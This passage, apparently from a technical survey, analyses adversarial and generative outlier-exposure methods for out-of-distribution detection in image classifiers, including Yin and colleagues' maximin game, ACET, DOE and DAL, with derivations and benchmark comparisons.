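$$m\log\alpha+\log(1-\alpha).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m/\alpha=1/(1-\alpha)$, and hence

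$$\alpha=\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

The table shows the three cases, with $m=0.5$ as an example of partial reach.

| ID data within reach | $D$ on ID data out of reach | $D$ on ID data within reach | $D$ on other inputs within reach | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none ($m=0$) | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| half ($m=0.5$) | 1 | 1/3 | at most 1/3 | −0.95 |
| all ($m=1$) | – | 1/2 | at most 1/2 | −1.39 |

A constant detector can do as well as a useful one only when the adversary can generate outliers that coincide with ID data. When the adversary can't, the only optimal detector outputs 1 on the data and 0 everywhere in $S$.

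When the adversary's reach is short, $D$ can take any value on inputs that are neither ID data nor in $S$, which is also the weakness of the classic GAN's discriminator. If the adversary can reach only some ID inputs, those inputs also get different scores from the rest. At $m=0.5$, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would reject half of the ID data.

The formula assumes that every outlier can reach every point of $S$, but in practice each outlier can move only a certain distance from its starting point. Suppose just 10% of the outliers can reach the exposed half of the ID data, and the rest are stuck where there is no data. The detector then maximises $0.5\log\alpha+0.1\log(1-\alpha)$, and the best $\alpha$ is 0.83 instead of 1/3.

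Yin and colleagues first used this objective to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. Limited reach is normal in that setting. Research on such attacks often limits the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, which rarely turns an image of one class into an image of another, so $m$ is close to zero. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker who exceeds the limit can find inputs on which training never constrained $D$, so they recommend a longer reach.

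### Results with and without an attack

For their image tests, Yin and colleagues drew the starting outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the method is a form of outlier exposure in which an adversary alters real outliers during training. Each ascent step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. To save time, they started training with $K=0$ steps and gradually raised $K$ to 10. This took 11 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 18 hours and 40 minutes when they used ten steps throughout. They also expected the gradual increase to reduce overfitting, because with a finite training set, an adversary that could move outliers any distance would push $D$ below one half everywhere except at the training images.

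The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. "Attacked" means the tester altered each OOD image to raise its score, changing each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range. ACET trains a classifier on outliers altered to raise its confidence, and GOOD gives a provable limit on how much small changes can raise that confidence.

| Method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
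|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 3.7 | 95.3 | 11.0 |
| GOOD | 97.1 | 58.9 | 92.9 | 54.7 |
| ACET | 92.4 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 74.5 |
| Yin and colleagues, $K=0$ | 99.6 | 1.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 |
| Yin and colleagues, $K=5$ | 97.4 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 81.8 |

The last two rows show the adversary's effect most clearly, because the outlier set and the network are the same in both. With $K=0$ the outliers do not move, and the method is an ordinary binary detector. Moving them five steps made the detector much harder to fool but slightly worse at recognising ordinary OOD images. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC under attack from 7.1% to 81.8%. Without an attack, it lowered AUROC by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by at least 0.6 points on each of the other four sets of real images in the test.

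The comparison with other methods is less exact, since Yin and colleagues took those methods' scores under attack from the paper that introduced GOOD. Strengthening the attack on their own detector, by raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 or restarting five times from random points, changed AUROC by less than 0.1 points. With SVHN as the ID data, a larger limit on the attack and $K=45$, their method scored 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on CIFAR-100. ACET scored 99.5% and 99.4%, so only the CIFAR-10 detector has a clear advantage.

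### Starting from noise

Uniform noise worked well as the starting distribution in two dimensions but failed on real images. Yin and colleagues trained a detector with CIFAR-10's airplanes as the ID data and noise as the starting outliers. The detector recognised noise perfectly, but with $K=15$ its AUROC was only 57.7% on ImageNet photographs, 57.1% on house numbers, 54.4% on CIFAR-100 and 51.4% on faces. The figures were about one point higher with $K=0$, so moving the outliers had not helped.

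They acknowledge that this seems to contradict their analysis. Their explanation is that real images lie on manifolds, fairly close to one another, while noise has to travel much further to reach them.

A rough calculation supports this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniformly random image of CIFAR's size typically lies at least 16 units from any given photograph. Fifteen steps of length 0.1, the length that worked in their other CIFAR-10 tests, cover at most 1.5 units. The adversary would then never come near the ID data, and the case $m=0$ would apply. The detector learns to output 1 on airplanes and 0 in the region around the noise, and nothing constrains its output on other photographs. More steps might close the gap, but each one adds computation to every round of training.

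The starting outliers therefore have to be real and varied, which makes generating outliers much less appealing in fields that have no large pool of real ones.

### What later versions found

In the 2022 version, Yin and colleagues interpret the detector as an energy-based model, with high $D$ meaning low energy. They show that it can learn only the support of the data, not the density. Even when the moved outliers match the data exactly, the updates stop only if $D$ is one half on all of the data, so a typical ID image and a very unusual one get the same score.

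They also found that training can be unstable even when the detector commits first, a problem the 2020 paper had not reported. When they trained on photographs of faces, the detector reached 100% accuracy within a few hundred iterations, while the outliers had barely moved and looked nothing like faces. The detector seems to have relied on a few low-level features, which gave the outliers no useful direction to climb. Yin and colleagues think this has the same root cause as mode collapse in GANs, and fixed it by penalizing steep slopes of $D$.

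With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, they compared the new detector with RATIO, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions in a neighbourhood around each outlier. This test limits the attack's total change to an image instead of its change to each pixel, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2020. Under attack, the new detector's AUROC was 81.6% on SVHN and 70.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.3% and 73.0% for RATIO. Without an attack, it was 93.0% and 88.3%, about three points below RATIO on both.

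Yin and colleagues let each outlier move by at most 0.5 units for this detector, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 1% of its range. That is too little to turn most web pictures into CIFAR-10 images, so the detector was probably close to the case $m=0$, and the theorem about an unlimited adversary explains little about its performance.

Their models of larger photographs allowed outliers to move much further, up to 80 units in the model for faces. Under an attack of up to 7 units, that model's AUROC stayed above 99% on all six OOD sets, while the model for churches scored 87% to 97%. When the attack could move images by 100 units, AUROC fell to between 0.2% and 13% across the models for faces, cats and churches. Yin and colleagues take this as a good sign, because an attack that strong should succeed, and a failure would have suggested that the detector only seemed robust because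 its gradients were of little use to the attacker. But at the maximin optimum no input scores above the ID data, so even an unlimited attack could only produce ties, and AUROC would not fall below 50%. Evidently, some inputs to these detectors still scored above nearly all of the ID data.

*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same game to train a single network that both classifies and generates images. The network was generally worse at OOD detection than RATIO. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it did about as well as a classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training and no outliers. The game's energy score detected uniform noise almost perfectly but did worse on real images than the largest softmax probability, so Yin and colleagues used the softmax probability when they compared their network with others.

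They attribute the gap to the objective, since RATIO's loss targets detection directly and theirs aims at realistic images. A version of their method that used RATIO's settings for cropping and distorting the training images did no better, so those differences do not explain the gap. They suggest adding RATIO's loss to their own but did not test the combination. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, 2026), the version published at a conference the following year, claims advances in image generation and robust classification in its abstract, which does not mention OOD detection.

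## How are worst-case outliers found near an existing outlier set?

Yin and colleagues' adversary starts from real outliers and moves them to where the detector's score is highest. Several other methods run a similar search but decide in advance how far it may go. Most of them minimise an objective of the form

$$\text{ID loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\ell_{\text{out}}(\tilde x)\Big],$$

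where $q$ is the distribution of the starting outliers, $\ell_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier loss, and $B(x)$ is the set of inputs that the adversary may put in the place of $x$. The inner maximisation finds the version of each outlier that the detector handles worst. The outer step then updates the detector on it. The methods differ mainly in how they define $B(x)$.

### Why the search needs a limit

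Suppose inputs lie on a line, the ID data are spread evenly between −2 and 0, and the only outlier is at 3. The detector's score is highest on the ID data and falls with distance from them. If the adversary can move the outlier by up to 1, it chooses 2, where the score is highest within that range. Training lowers the score there, and the detector can still accept all the ID data. But nothing constrains the score between 0 and 2, so an unfamiliar input at 1 may be accepted as ID.

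If the outlier may move by 4, it can reach any point from −1 to 7, a range that includes half of the data. The adversary puts it among the data, where the score is highest, and training then teaches the detector to reject normal inputs. With a binary loss, the best output on the half of the data within range falls from 1 to 1/3, as in the case $m=0.5$ of Yin and colleagues' game. The larger limit forces the score at the point 1 down to at most 1/3, but it also lowers the scores of half of the ID data to at most 1/3.

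The best limit here is just under 3, but nobody knows the corresponding distance for photographs. A single limit may also not suit every outlier. For example, an outlier at 10 with a limit of 2.9 gets no closer than 7.1.

### Changing the pixels

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). Its starting outliers are blurred and rescaled noise images, half made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random. ACET alters each noise image with 40 gradient steps that raise the classifier's top log-probability, $\max_k \log p_k$, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then updates the classifier with one step that lowers this quantity on the altered noise, together with the classification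 loss on ID data.

Hein and colleagues found that training on unaltered noise left the classifier highly confident on images near the noise images. They reported that ACET greatly reduced confidence there and on unrelated image datasets. However, with ACET's loss, as with WOOD's, the classifier learns only slowly from the outliers it gets most wrong.

They warn that if the outliers and the ID data overlap, the worst point in the ball may be a real ID input. Starting from noise makes this very unlikely, even with a limit as large as 0.3. A random pixel value has at most a 60% chance of being within 0.3 of the matching value in a given photograph. For all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, the chance is at most $0.6^{3072}$, or less than 1 in $10^{681}$. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels alike, so this figure doesn't apply exactly to ACET's noise, but the altered images that Hein and colleagues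 show don't resemble the data. However, such outliers give a detector little information about the boundary close to the data, which is where Yin and colleagues' detector failed when it started from noise.

*ATOM* (2020) starts from a large pool of auxiliary outliers and picks the ones closest to the detector's current boundary. In its toy example, outliers are scattered evenly around clusters of ID points. Most randomly drawn outliers are easy to detect, so they leave the boundary loose, while the selected ones tighten it. This selection is a worst-case search limited to images in the pool, so it cannot return an ID image unless the pool already contains one.

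The method also trains the detector to reject outliers after small adversarial changes, which requires a margin between the boundary and the outliers. In the example on the line, if an attacker can move inputs by 1, the boundary has to be below 2 for the detector to keep rejecting the outlier at 3. An outlier already near the boundary is more useful for creating this margin than one far away.

*RODEO* (2025) generates the starting outlier set by combining ID training images with words related to ID class labels. The resulting outliers are close to the ID data. Unlike the other methods here, it uses image generation, but it adapts the outliers to each ID dataset and needs no pool of suitable photographs. It is designed to keep detection reliable when an attacker alters the test images.

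### Changing the model instead of the data

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), which perturbs the detector's weights instead of the pixels of existing outliers. The aim is to find larger changes than small pixel changes can produce, since those cannot, for example, turn a texture into a building.

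The idea rests on a simple identity. If a layer with weights $W$ receives features $z$, then

$$\big[W(I+\epsilon A)\big]z=W\big[(I+\epsilon A)z\big],$$

so a change to the weights has the same effect as a change to the features. With a weight of 2 and a feature of 3, raising the weight by 10% gives 6.6, as does raising the feature to 3.3.

Wang, Ye and colleagues extend this to a whole network and prove that the perturbation amounts to changing the input distribution. The proof requires invertible weight matrices, and therefore layers of equal width, which most image networks do not have. It also shows only that the new distribution differs from the old one, not that its samples are useful outliers.

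The adversary chooses a perturbation $P$ of norm at most 1, which the method multiplies by a strength $\epsilon$. The objective is

$$\min_W\;\mathcal L_{\text{ID}}(W)+\lambda\max_{\|P\|\le1}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{out}}(W+\epsilon P)-\min_{W'}\mathcal L_{\text{out}}(W'+\epsilon P)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the regret, the outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any weights could achieve. Using the regret is meant to avoid wasting effort on outliers that no network could handle.

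As written, however, the subtraction makes no difference to the search. Because $W'$ can be any weights, so can $W'+\epsilon P$, and the inner minimum is the same for every $P$. The perturbation with the highest regret is therefore also the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100, the regret version had an FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 30.3% for a version that used only the loss. Training estimates the regret by rescaling the logits slightly and measuring how steeply the outlier loss changes, and this estimate probably explains the gap.

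In each round, the adversary takes one gradient step on this estimate, starting from $P=0$, and averages the result with those from earlier rounds. The outer update then lowers the classification loss at the original weights and the outlier loss at the perturbed weights. All outliers in a batch share the same perturbation, whereas ACET alters each image separately.

Wang, Ye and colleagues assume that the transformed outliers are still OOD, because nothing in the regret explicitly moves them towards the data. This assumption is doubtful because the adversary searches for outliers that make the classifier confident, and a trained classifier is confident on ID data.

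With Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers, DOE lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 45.7% for ordinary outlier exposure to 25.4%. But DOE was scored by the largest logit and outlier exposure by the largest softmax probability. When both used the largest logit, outlier exposure had 36.0%, so about half of the gain came from the change of score. Adding random noise to the weights, without any search, gave 32.5%. Adversarial changes to the pixels gave 45.2%, which suggests that they add little variety when the test images are unaltered.

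### All distributions within a set distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limit the outliers' distribution as a whole. Their method, DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning), lets the adversary choose any distribution $q'$ within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers:

$$\min_w\;\mathcal L_{\text{ID}}(w)+\lambda\sup_{W(q',q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{q'}[\ell_{\text{out}}].$$

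A Wasserstein limit of 1 restricts only how far the outliers move on average, so it is looser than a limit of 1 on each outlier. If many outliers sit at 3 on the line, the adversary can move a third of them to the edge of the data at 0 and leave the others where they are, which makes the average move 1.

Searching over all distributions is not feasible, but a standard duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search for each of the $m$ outliers:

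$$\sup_{W(q',q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{q'}[\ell_{\text{out}}]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the distance between two inputs and $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of distance moved. Suppose the outlier loss is 3 on the data and 0 elsewhere. Moving an outlier from 3 to the data raises its loss by 3 and incurs a penalty of $3\gamma$, so there is a net gain only if $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\rho=1$, the right-hand side is smallest at $\gamma=1$, where it equals 1. This matches the direct calculation, in which a third of the outliers have a loss of 3.

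DAL searches among the network's feature vectors, where $c$ is the sum of the absolute changes. Each round has three steps:

1. Add a little random noise $p$ to each outlier's features, then take ten gradient steps that raise $\ell_{\text{out}}-\gamma\|p\|_1$.
2. Raise $\gamma$ if the outliers moved by more than $\rho$ on average, and lower it if they moved by less.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers the classification loss on ID data and the outlier loss on the moved features.

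(The printed formula that keeps $\gamma$ within its allowed range would always set it to zero, apparently by a slip.)

### The error bound

DAL comes with a bound on its loss on OOD data that differ from the auxiliary outliers. Let $R(w)$ be the ID loss plus $\lambda$ times the outlier loss on the OOD data met in use, whose distribution is $q_{\text{test}}$. Let $R_\rho(w)$ be the same sum with the worst distribution in the ball in place of $q_{\text{test}}$. The trained weights $\hat w$ then satisfy

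$$R(\hat w)\le\min_w R_\rho(w)+\lambda L\max\{W(q_{\text{test}},q)-\rho,\,0\}+r(n,m)$$

with probability at least $1-4e^{-t}$. The last term is the error from having only $n$ ID samples and $m$ outliers. It grows with $t$ and, under further conditions on the network, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$.

The theorem assumes independent samples and bounded losses, but the usual classification loss is bounded only if the logits are. It also assumes that the outlier loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $L$ may be very large for a deep network. The weights $\hat w$ must minimize the training objective exactly, which gradient training does not guarantee. Wang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose and that, for their algorithm, it applies only to distances between features. The theorem keeps the distance fixed, but those features change during training.

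The table shows how the bound could behave if the real OOD data lie at distance 5 from the auxiliary outliers, with $\lambda=1$ and $L=0.2$. The values in the second column are invented, and the sum leaves out the sampling error.

| Radius $\rho$ | Lowest worst-case loss | Penalty for distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

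Increasing the radius $\rho$ up to the true distance never worsens the bound. A lemma in the appendix of Wang, Fang and colleagues' paper implies that, per unit of $\rho$, the worst-case loss rises by at most $\lambda L$ while the penalty falls by exactly $\lambda L$. The trade-off they describe between the two middle columns therefore starts only beyond the true distance. Since a developer doesn't know that distance, they can't use the bound to choose $\rho$.

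### Choosing the limit in practice

In experiments with DAL, detection fell close to chance when the limit was far too large. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings at their defaults, FPR95 stayed between 2.6% and 3.0% for radii from 0.01 to 10, but rose to 95.5% at a radius of 100, with an AUROC of 50.7%. Wang, Fang and colleagues attribute similar failures at low values of $\gamma$ to outliers moving into the region of the ID data, as in the example on the line.

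The flat results below 10 are harder to interpret. Ordinary outlier exposure had 4.7%, so DAL kept most of its advantage even when the outliers were supposed to move by only 0.01 on average. Either very small moves are enough on CIFAR-10, or the gradual adjustment of $\gamma$ did not enforce the limit.

DOE is also sensitive to its limit on perturbation strength. With a fixed strength, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 32.7% at 0.0001, 27.3% at 0.01 and 53.2% at 0.1, and the result at 0.1 was worse than that of ordinary outlier exposure. Drawing the strength at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 gave 25.2%. Varying the size of the perturbation may therefore matter as much as choosing the right size. Both groups chose their settings using held-out ID data and auxiliary outliers, so a developer could tune these methods without examples of the test outliers.

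With well-chosen limits, these methods reduce classification accuracy only slightly, if at all. DOE classified 74.5% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 75.3% for outlier exposure and 74.0% for a plain classifier. On CIFAR-10, DOE was 0.4 points below outlier exposure, and on ImageNet the two were practically equal. Wang, Fang and colleagues report that DAL also keeps accuracy high.

Pixel changes worsen the detection of unaltered outliers. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, ACET was far harder to fool than outlier exposure but did worse without an attack, so a developer who doesn't expect attacks would gain little from using it.

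### How the methods compare

Wang, Fang and colleagues tested several of these methods using the same network, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers. The table gives each method's FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets (lower is better). POEM is another method that selects informative outliers from a pool.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 4.7 | 43.1 |
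| Energy margin loss | 3.5 | 36.3 |
| ATOM | 2.8 | 37.8 |
| POEM | 2.8 | 34.8 |
| DOE | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| DAL | 2.7 | 29.7 |

The best three methods are nearly tied on CIFAR-10, and only CIFAR-100 separates them clearly. DAL's gain over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 also held up over five training runs, where DAL averaged 30.2% and outlier exposure 41.5%. But as with DOE, much of the difference depends on the score. When both methods used ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring, DAL had 29.7% and outlier exposure 33.8%, so DAL's advantage fell from 13.5 points to 4.1.

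DOE beat outlier exposure by only 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 in this test, far less than in its own paper, although the two papers share a first author. This may be because the training outliers differed. Transforming images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, may add variety that the much larger web collection already had.

The most recent of these methods, *RODEO*, reports an AUROC up to 50% better than existing methods on attacked images, and competitive results on unaltered ones. The 50% figure is a best case, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain. It was also measured on attacked images, while the results for DOE and DAL are for unaltered ones, so the published figures do not show which approach is now the strongest.

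## When is the optimal solution unique, and when is it a set?

A game between a generator and a detector can have many optimal solutions, and only some of them may give a useful detector. The distribution of the generated samples, the generator map that produces it, and the detector can each be unique or not.

The generator's map from noise to samples is almost never unique, because rearranging the noise can leave the samples' distribution unchanged. This is harmless, since the detector receives only the samples. Whether the distribution and the detector are unique matters more, and a game can uniquely determine one without the other. The classic GAN, for example, has a single optimal $p_G$, but its optimal discriminator can output any value where there is no data.

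### Why samples off the data have no fixed place

Barnett proves that the classic objective is convex in $p_G$. Convexity is not enough for uniqueness, because a convex function can have a flat bottom. Once the ideal discriminator has replied, each point $x$ contributes

$$\varphi(p_G)=p_{\text{in}}\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_G}+p_G\log\frac{p_G}{p_{\text{in}}+p_G},\qquad \varphi''(p_G)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_G\,(p_{\text{in}}+p_G)}.$$

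Where there is ID data, the second derivative is positive. If two optimal solutions differed there, their average would have a better objective value than either, so the optimal density is unique on the data. Where $p_{\text{in}}=0$, the contribution is zero for every value of $p_G$, so moving generated samples within that region doesn't change the objective.

The optimum of the classic game puts every sample on the data, so this flatness matters only once a new term pushes samples off the data, as an outlier generator requires.

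### The log 2 threshold

Lee and colleagues add such a term, which penalises samples that the classifier labels confidently. They expect the optimal samples to lie on the low-density boundary of the ID data, but they do not solve the objective. The solution below is not in their paper and assumes a fixed classifier and an ideal discriminator.

Let $c$ be the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output. Suppose $c$ has the same value at every ID input, and that it is zero for at least some inputs off the data. Adding a little generated density at a point then changes the objective at the rate

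$$\beta c+\log(1-D).$$

At a point off the data where the KL divergence is zero, $D=0$ and the rate is zero. If the generator copies the data, $D=1/2$ on the data and the rate there is $\beta c-\log 2$. If $\beta c$ is at most $\log 2\approx0.69$, moving samples off the data gains nothing. The unique optimum is then $p_G=p_{\text{in}}$, and the extra term has no effect on the samples.

Above the threshold, the generator moves samples off the data until the two rates are equal. If a share $s$ stays, $p_G=s\,p_{\text{in}}$ on the data and $1-D=s/(1+s)$. Setting the rate to zero gives

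$$\beta c+\log\frac{s}{1+s}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{1}{e^{\beta c}-1}.$$

At $\beta c=\log 2$ the formula gives $s=1$, so the two cases agree there. The remaining share, $1-s$, can lie at any zero-KL points, near the data or far from it.

If a ten-class classifier gives an ID image a probability of 0.99 for one class and splits the other 0.01 evenly among the rest, then $c\approx3.82$, and the share depends on $\beta$ as follows.

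| $\beta$ | $\beta c$ | Share of samples on the ID data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 17% |
| 1 | 3.82 | 2% |

At $\beta=1$, the objective is $3.82-1.39=2.43$ for copying the data, 0 for avoiding it completely, and $-0.02$ for the 2% solution, which is slightly better than avoidance.

The threshold also changes during training because $c$ grows as the classifier becomes more confident. With $\beta=0.1$, the generator should copy the data until the classifier's confidence reaches about 99.97%.

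Real classifiers are more confident on some ID images than others. If the optimum still has samples off the data, the ratio $p_G/p_{\text{in}}$ at an ID image is $1/(e^{\beta c(x)}-1)$, which is larger where the classifier is less confident. Suppose the classifier assigns 1% of ID images a probability of 0.5 for one class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, and assigns all other ID images 0.99 for one class. At $\beta=1$, the hard 1% would supply about half of the generated samples that land on the data. Training on these samples would then make the classifier even less confident on the hard images.

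### What happens when the classifier learns too

Lee and colleagues train the classifier at the same time, so $c$ is not fixed. This creates further solutions, which their paper doesn't discuss.

Suppose the generator copies the data and the classifier gives its best reply. Each ID image then counts once towards its own class and $\beta$ times towards uniform probabilities. The best probability for the correct class is

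$$\frac{1+\beta/K}{1+\beta},$$

which is 0.55 with ten classes and $\beta=1$. Each of the other classes gets 0.05. This output has $c\approx0.45$, and since $\beta c$ is below $\log 2$, the generator has no reason to stop copying. With ten classes, $\beta c$ peaks at about 0.46 over all values of $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ cannot remove this solution.

In a second, opposite solution, the classifier is completely confident on the data, and every sample lies off the data, where the classifier is unsure about it. Neither the generator nor the classifier can improve on this by changing alone. This solution is useful, but at $\beta=1$ its joint objective totals 0, which is worse than the $-0.34$ obtained when the generator copies the data.

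Training need not end at either extreme. In Vernekar and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment, joint training put samples near the edges of the data but covered only part of the boundary. Even ideal joint training does not guarantee that the generator will avoid the data, and the result may depend on how the networks are initialized.

### Where a classifier is unsure

The solutions above the threshold all place their off-data samples at zero-KL points, where the classifier is completely unsure. Vernekar and colleagues drew their ID data from two round clusters centred at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$, each with standard deviation 1. An ideal classifier trained only on these clusters has log-odds of $20x_1$, where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate, so it is completely unsure only on the vertical line halfway between the clusters.

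The generator could therefore put its samples at $(0,0)$, at $(0,1000)$ or anywhere else on this line and get the same score. It would put none at $(14,0)$, just beyond the right-hand cluster, because the classifier gives one class a probability of almost 1 there, and no solution surrounds the clusters. This supports Vernekar and colleagues' objection that Lee and colleagues' demonstration relied on a classifier already trained on outliers all around the data.

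With more classes, the condition for a completely unsure output is stricter because all $K$ logits must be equal. Vernekar and colleagues consider even a tie for the fastest-growing logit highly unlikely far from the data, unless training enforces it. The generator does poorly when it places samples in far regions where the classifier is overconfident, so overconfidence can accidentally keep samples closer to the data. But the generator then never supplies the distant inputs on which the classifier is most wrong.

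### Adding a distance to the objective

A Wasserstein distance can replace the two GAN terms, so that samples far from the data cost more than samples nearby. The generator then minimises

$$W(p_{\text{in}},p_G)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[c].$$

Here $W$ measures how far the ID data would have to move to become the generated samples. Because the generator chooses the destinations, the problem splits into a separate choice for each data point $x$, which moves to the $y$ that minimises

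$$\|x-y\|+\beta c(y).$$

If almost every data point has only one optimal destination, the optimal $p_G$ is unique. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly between $-2$ and 0 on a line, and the penalty $\beta c$ is 0.5 on the data and zero just outside. Points within 0.5 of an edge move to that edge, because the distance is less than the penalty for staying. A quarter of the samples end up at each edge, and the other half stay put. Raising $\beta c$ to 1 or more sends every point to its nearest edge.

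Copying is still possible if the classifier's confidence $c$ changes slowly enough. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Each unit a point moves away from $x$ then lowers the confidence term by at most $\beta L$ and raises the distance term by 1, so when $\beta L$ is below 1 no point moves and $p_G=p_{\text{in}}$. This threshold depends on how steeply the classifier's confidence falls, whereas the threshold in Lee and colleagues' objective depends on how high that confidence is.

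For the two clusters, the distance term determines where along the vertical line the samples go. At $\beta=1$, each data point moves sideways and stops 0.01 units from the line, so the samples stay within a few units of $(0,0)$ and none lie at $(0,1000)$. They still don't surround the clusters, because the distance term doesn't change where the classifier is unsure.

Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, built a generator of this kind with a better measure of ignorance. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, and the measure, called vacuity, is $K/\sum_k\alpha_k$. With three classes, $(50,1,1)$ has a vacuity of 0.06, $(50,50,50)$ has 0.02 and $(1,1,1)$ has 1. The last two both give every class the same probability, but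 $(50,50,50)$, which an ambiguous ID image might produce, has plenty of evidence, while $(1,1,1)$ has none. Vacuity could therefore be high on all sides of the data, including places where the predicted probabilities do not tie.

Their generator minimises the Wasserstein distance to the data minus $\beta$ times the average vacuity of its samples. Vacuity lies between 0 and 1, so moving a data point can raise its weighted vacuity by less than $\beta$, and at the ideal optimum every point moves a distance of less than $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, such a move is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than 2% of its range, and most images changed this little would still look like ID data.

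Hu and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their method does not depend on reaching the optimum. The generator's samples start far from the data and move closer during training, and the classifier trains on all the intermediate samples. As in SO-GAAL, the generator produces the useful outliers before it reaches the solution. Hu and colleagues found that near and far outliers were equally important, and report a 7% improvement over the best competing method with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

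### Adding randomness to the adversary

An entropy term is another way to make the generated distribution unique. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) uses a distribution of this type to test detectors. Instead of searching for the single input that a detector handles worst, it samples from

$$p(x)\propto e^{-f(x)/T},$$

where $f$ is the detector's score, with low values for inputs that look in-distribution. The temperature $T$ determines how strongly the samples favour the worst inputs. If two images score 0.1 and 0.2, the first gets 73% of the samples at $T=0.1$ and more than 99.99% at $T=0.01$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes the same as the worst-case search.

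By a standard result, this is the only distribution that minimises the average score minus $T$ times the entropy. When $T$ is zero and two inputs tie for the lowest score, the adversary can use any mixture of the two or put all its probability on one, which allows mode collapse. When $T$ is positive, it must give both the same probability.

The same entropy term would also make the distribution of Lee and colleagues' off-data samples unique if the input space is bounded. The samples would spread evenly over all the zero-KL points. But this might not help much for images, because nearly all possible pixel arrays look like static. A generator would probably need both an entropy term for variety and a distance term to keep samples near the data.

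### When the set contains detectors

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, studied a game with a set of optimal detectors. Their detector is a function $r(x)$ that gives the probability of rejecting input $x$, and it may reject at most a share $\delta$ of normal data. The detector is fixed first, and the adversary then chooses an allowed distribution of attacks. An optimal detector maximizes the lowest rejection rate over all allowed distributions.

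If the adversary may choose any distribution, it sends only the input that the detector is least likely to reject. When a detector may reject at most 5% of normal data ($\delta=5\%$), it cannot guarantee a rejection rate above 5%, because it would then have to reject more than 5% of the normal data too. Every optimal detector rejects each normal input with probability 5% and every other input with probability at least 5%. A detector that rejects all inputs with probability 5% is therefore optimal, like the constant detector in Yin and colleagues' maximin game.

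El-Yaniv and Nisenson also show that random decisions can help the detector. A detector that always makes the same decision about an input has to accept some normal input every time. An unlimited adversary would send only that input, so the detector would catch no attacks, whereas the random detector would catch 5%. Better guarantees require limits on the adversary, and they solve several versions of the problem with such limits. For continuous data, they train a two-class classifier against a synthetic outlier distribution and use it to reject low-density regions. They prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning it approaches the intended answer as the amount of data grows.

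### Song and colleagues' theorems

Song and colleagues give a theorem about the optimal solutions of SEE-OoD, the game in which a few real outliers guide the generator. At the optimum, the detector assigns every ID input to its correct class with full confidence and gives every real outlier equal probability for all $K$ classes. The optimal generators form a set, which includes any generator whose samples all get equal class probabilities from the detector. Song and colleagues say the classic GAN has a unique solution, and attribute the difference to SEE-OoD's score, which compresses $K$ probabilities into one number.

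The classic GAN has a unique distribution but not a unique map or discriminator, so the contrast is only partly right. The generator has so much freedom because compression lets very different inputs share a score, but this does not explain the detector's freedom. The detector's output on real outliers is unique because only the uniform output reaches the highest score. The theorem does not constrain the detector's output on inputs that are neither ID data nor outliers.

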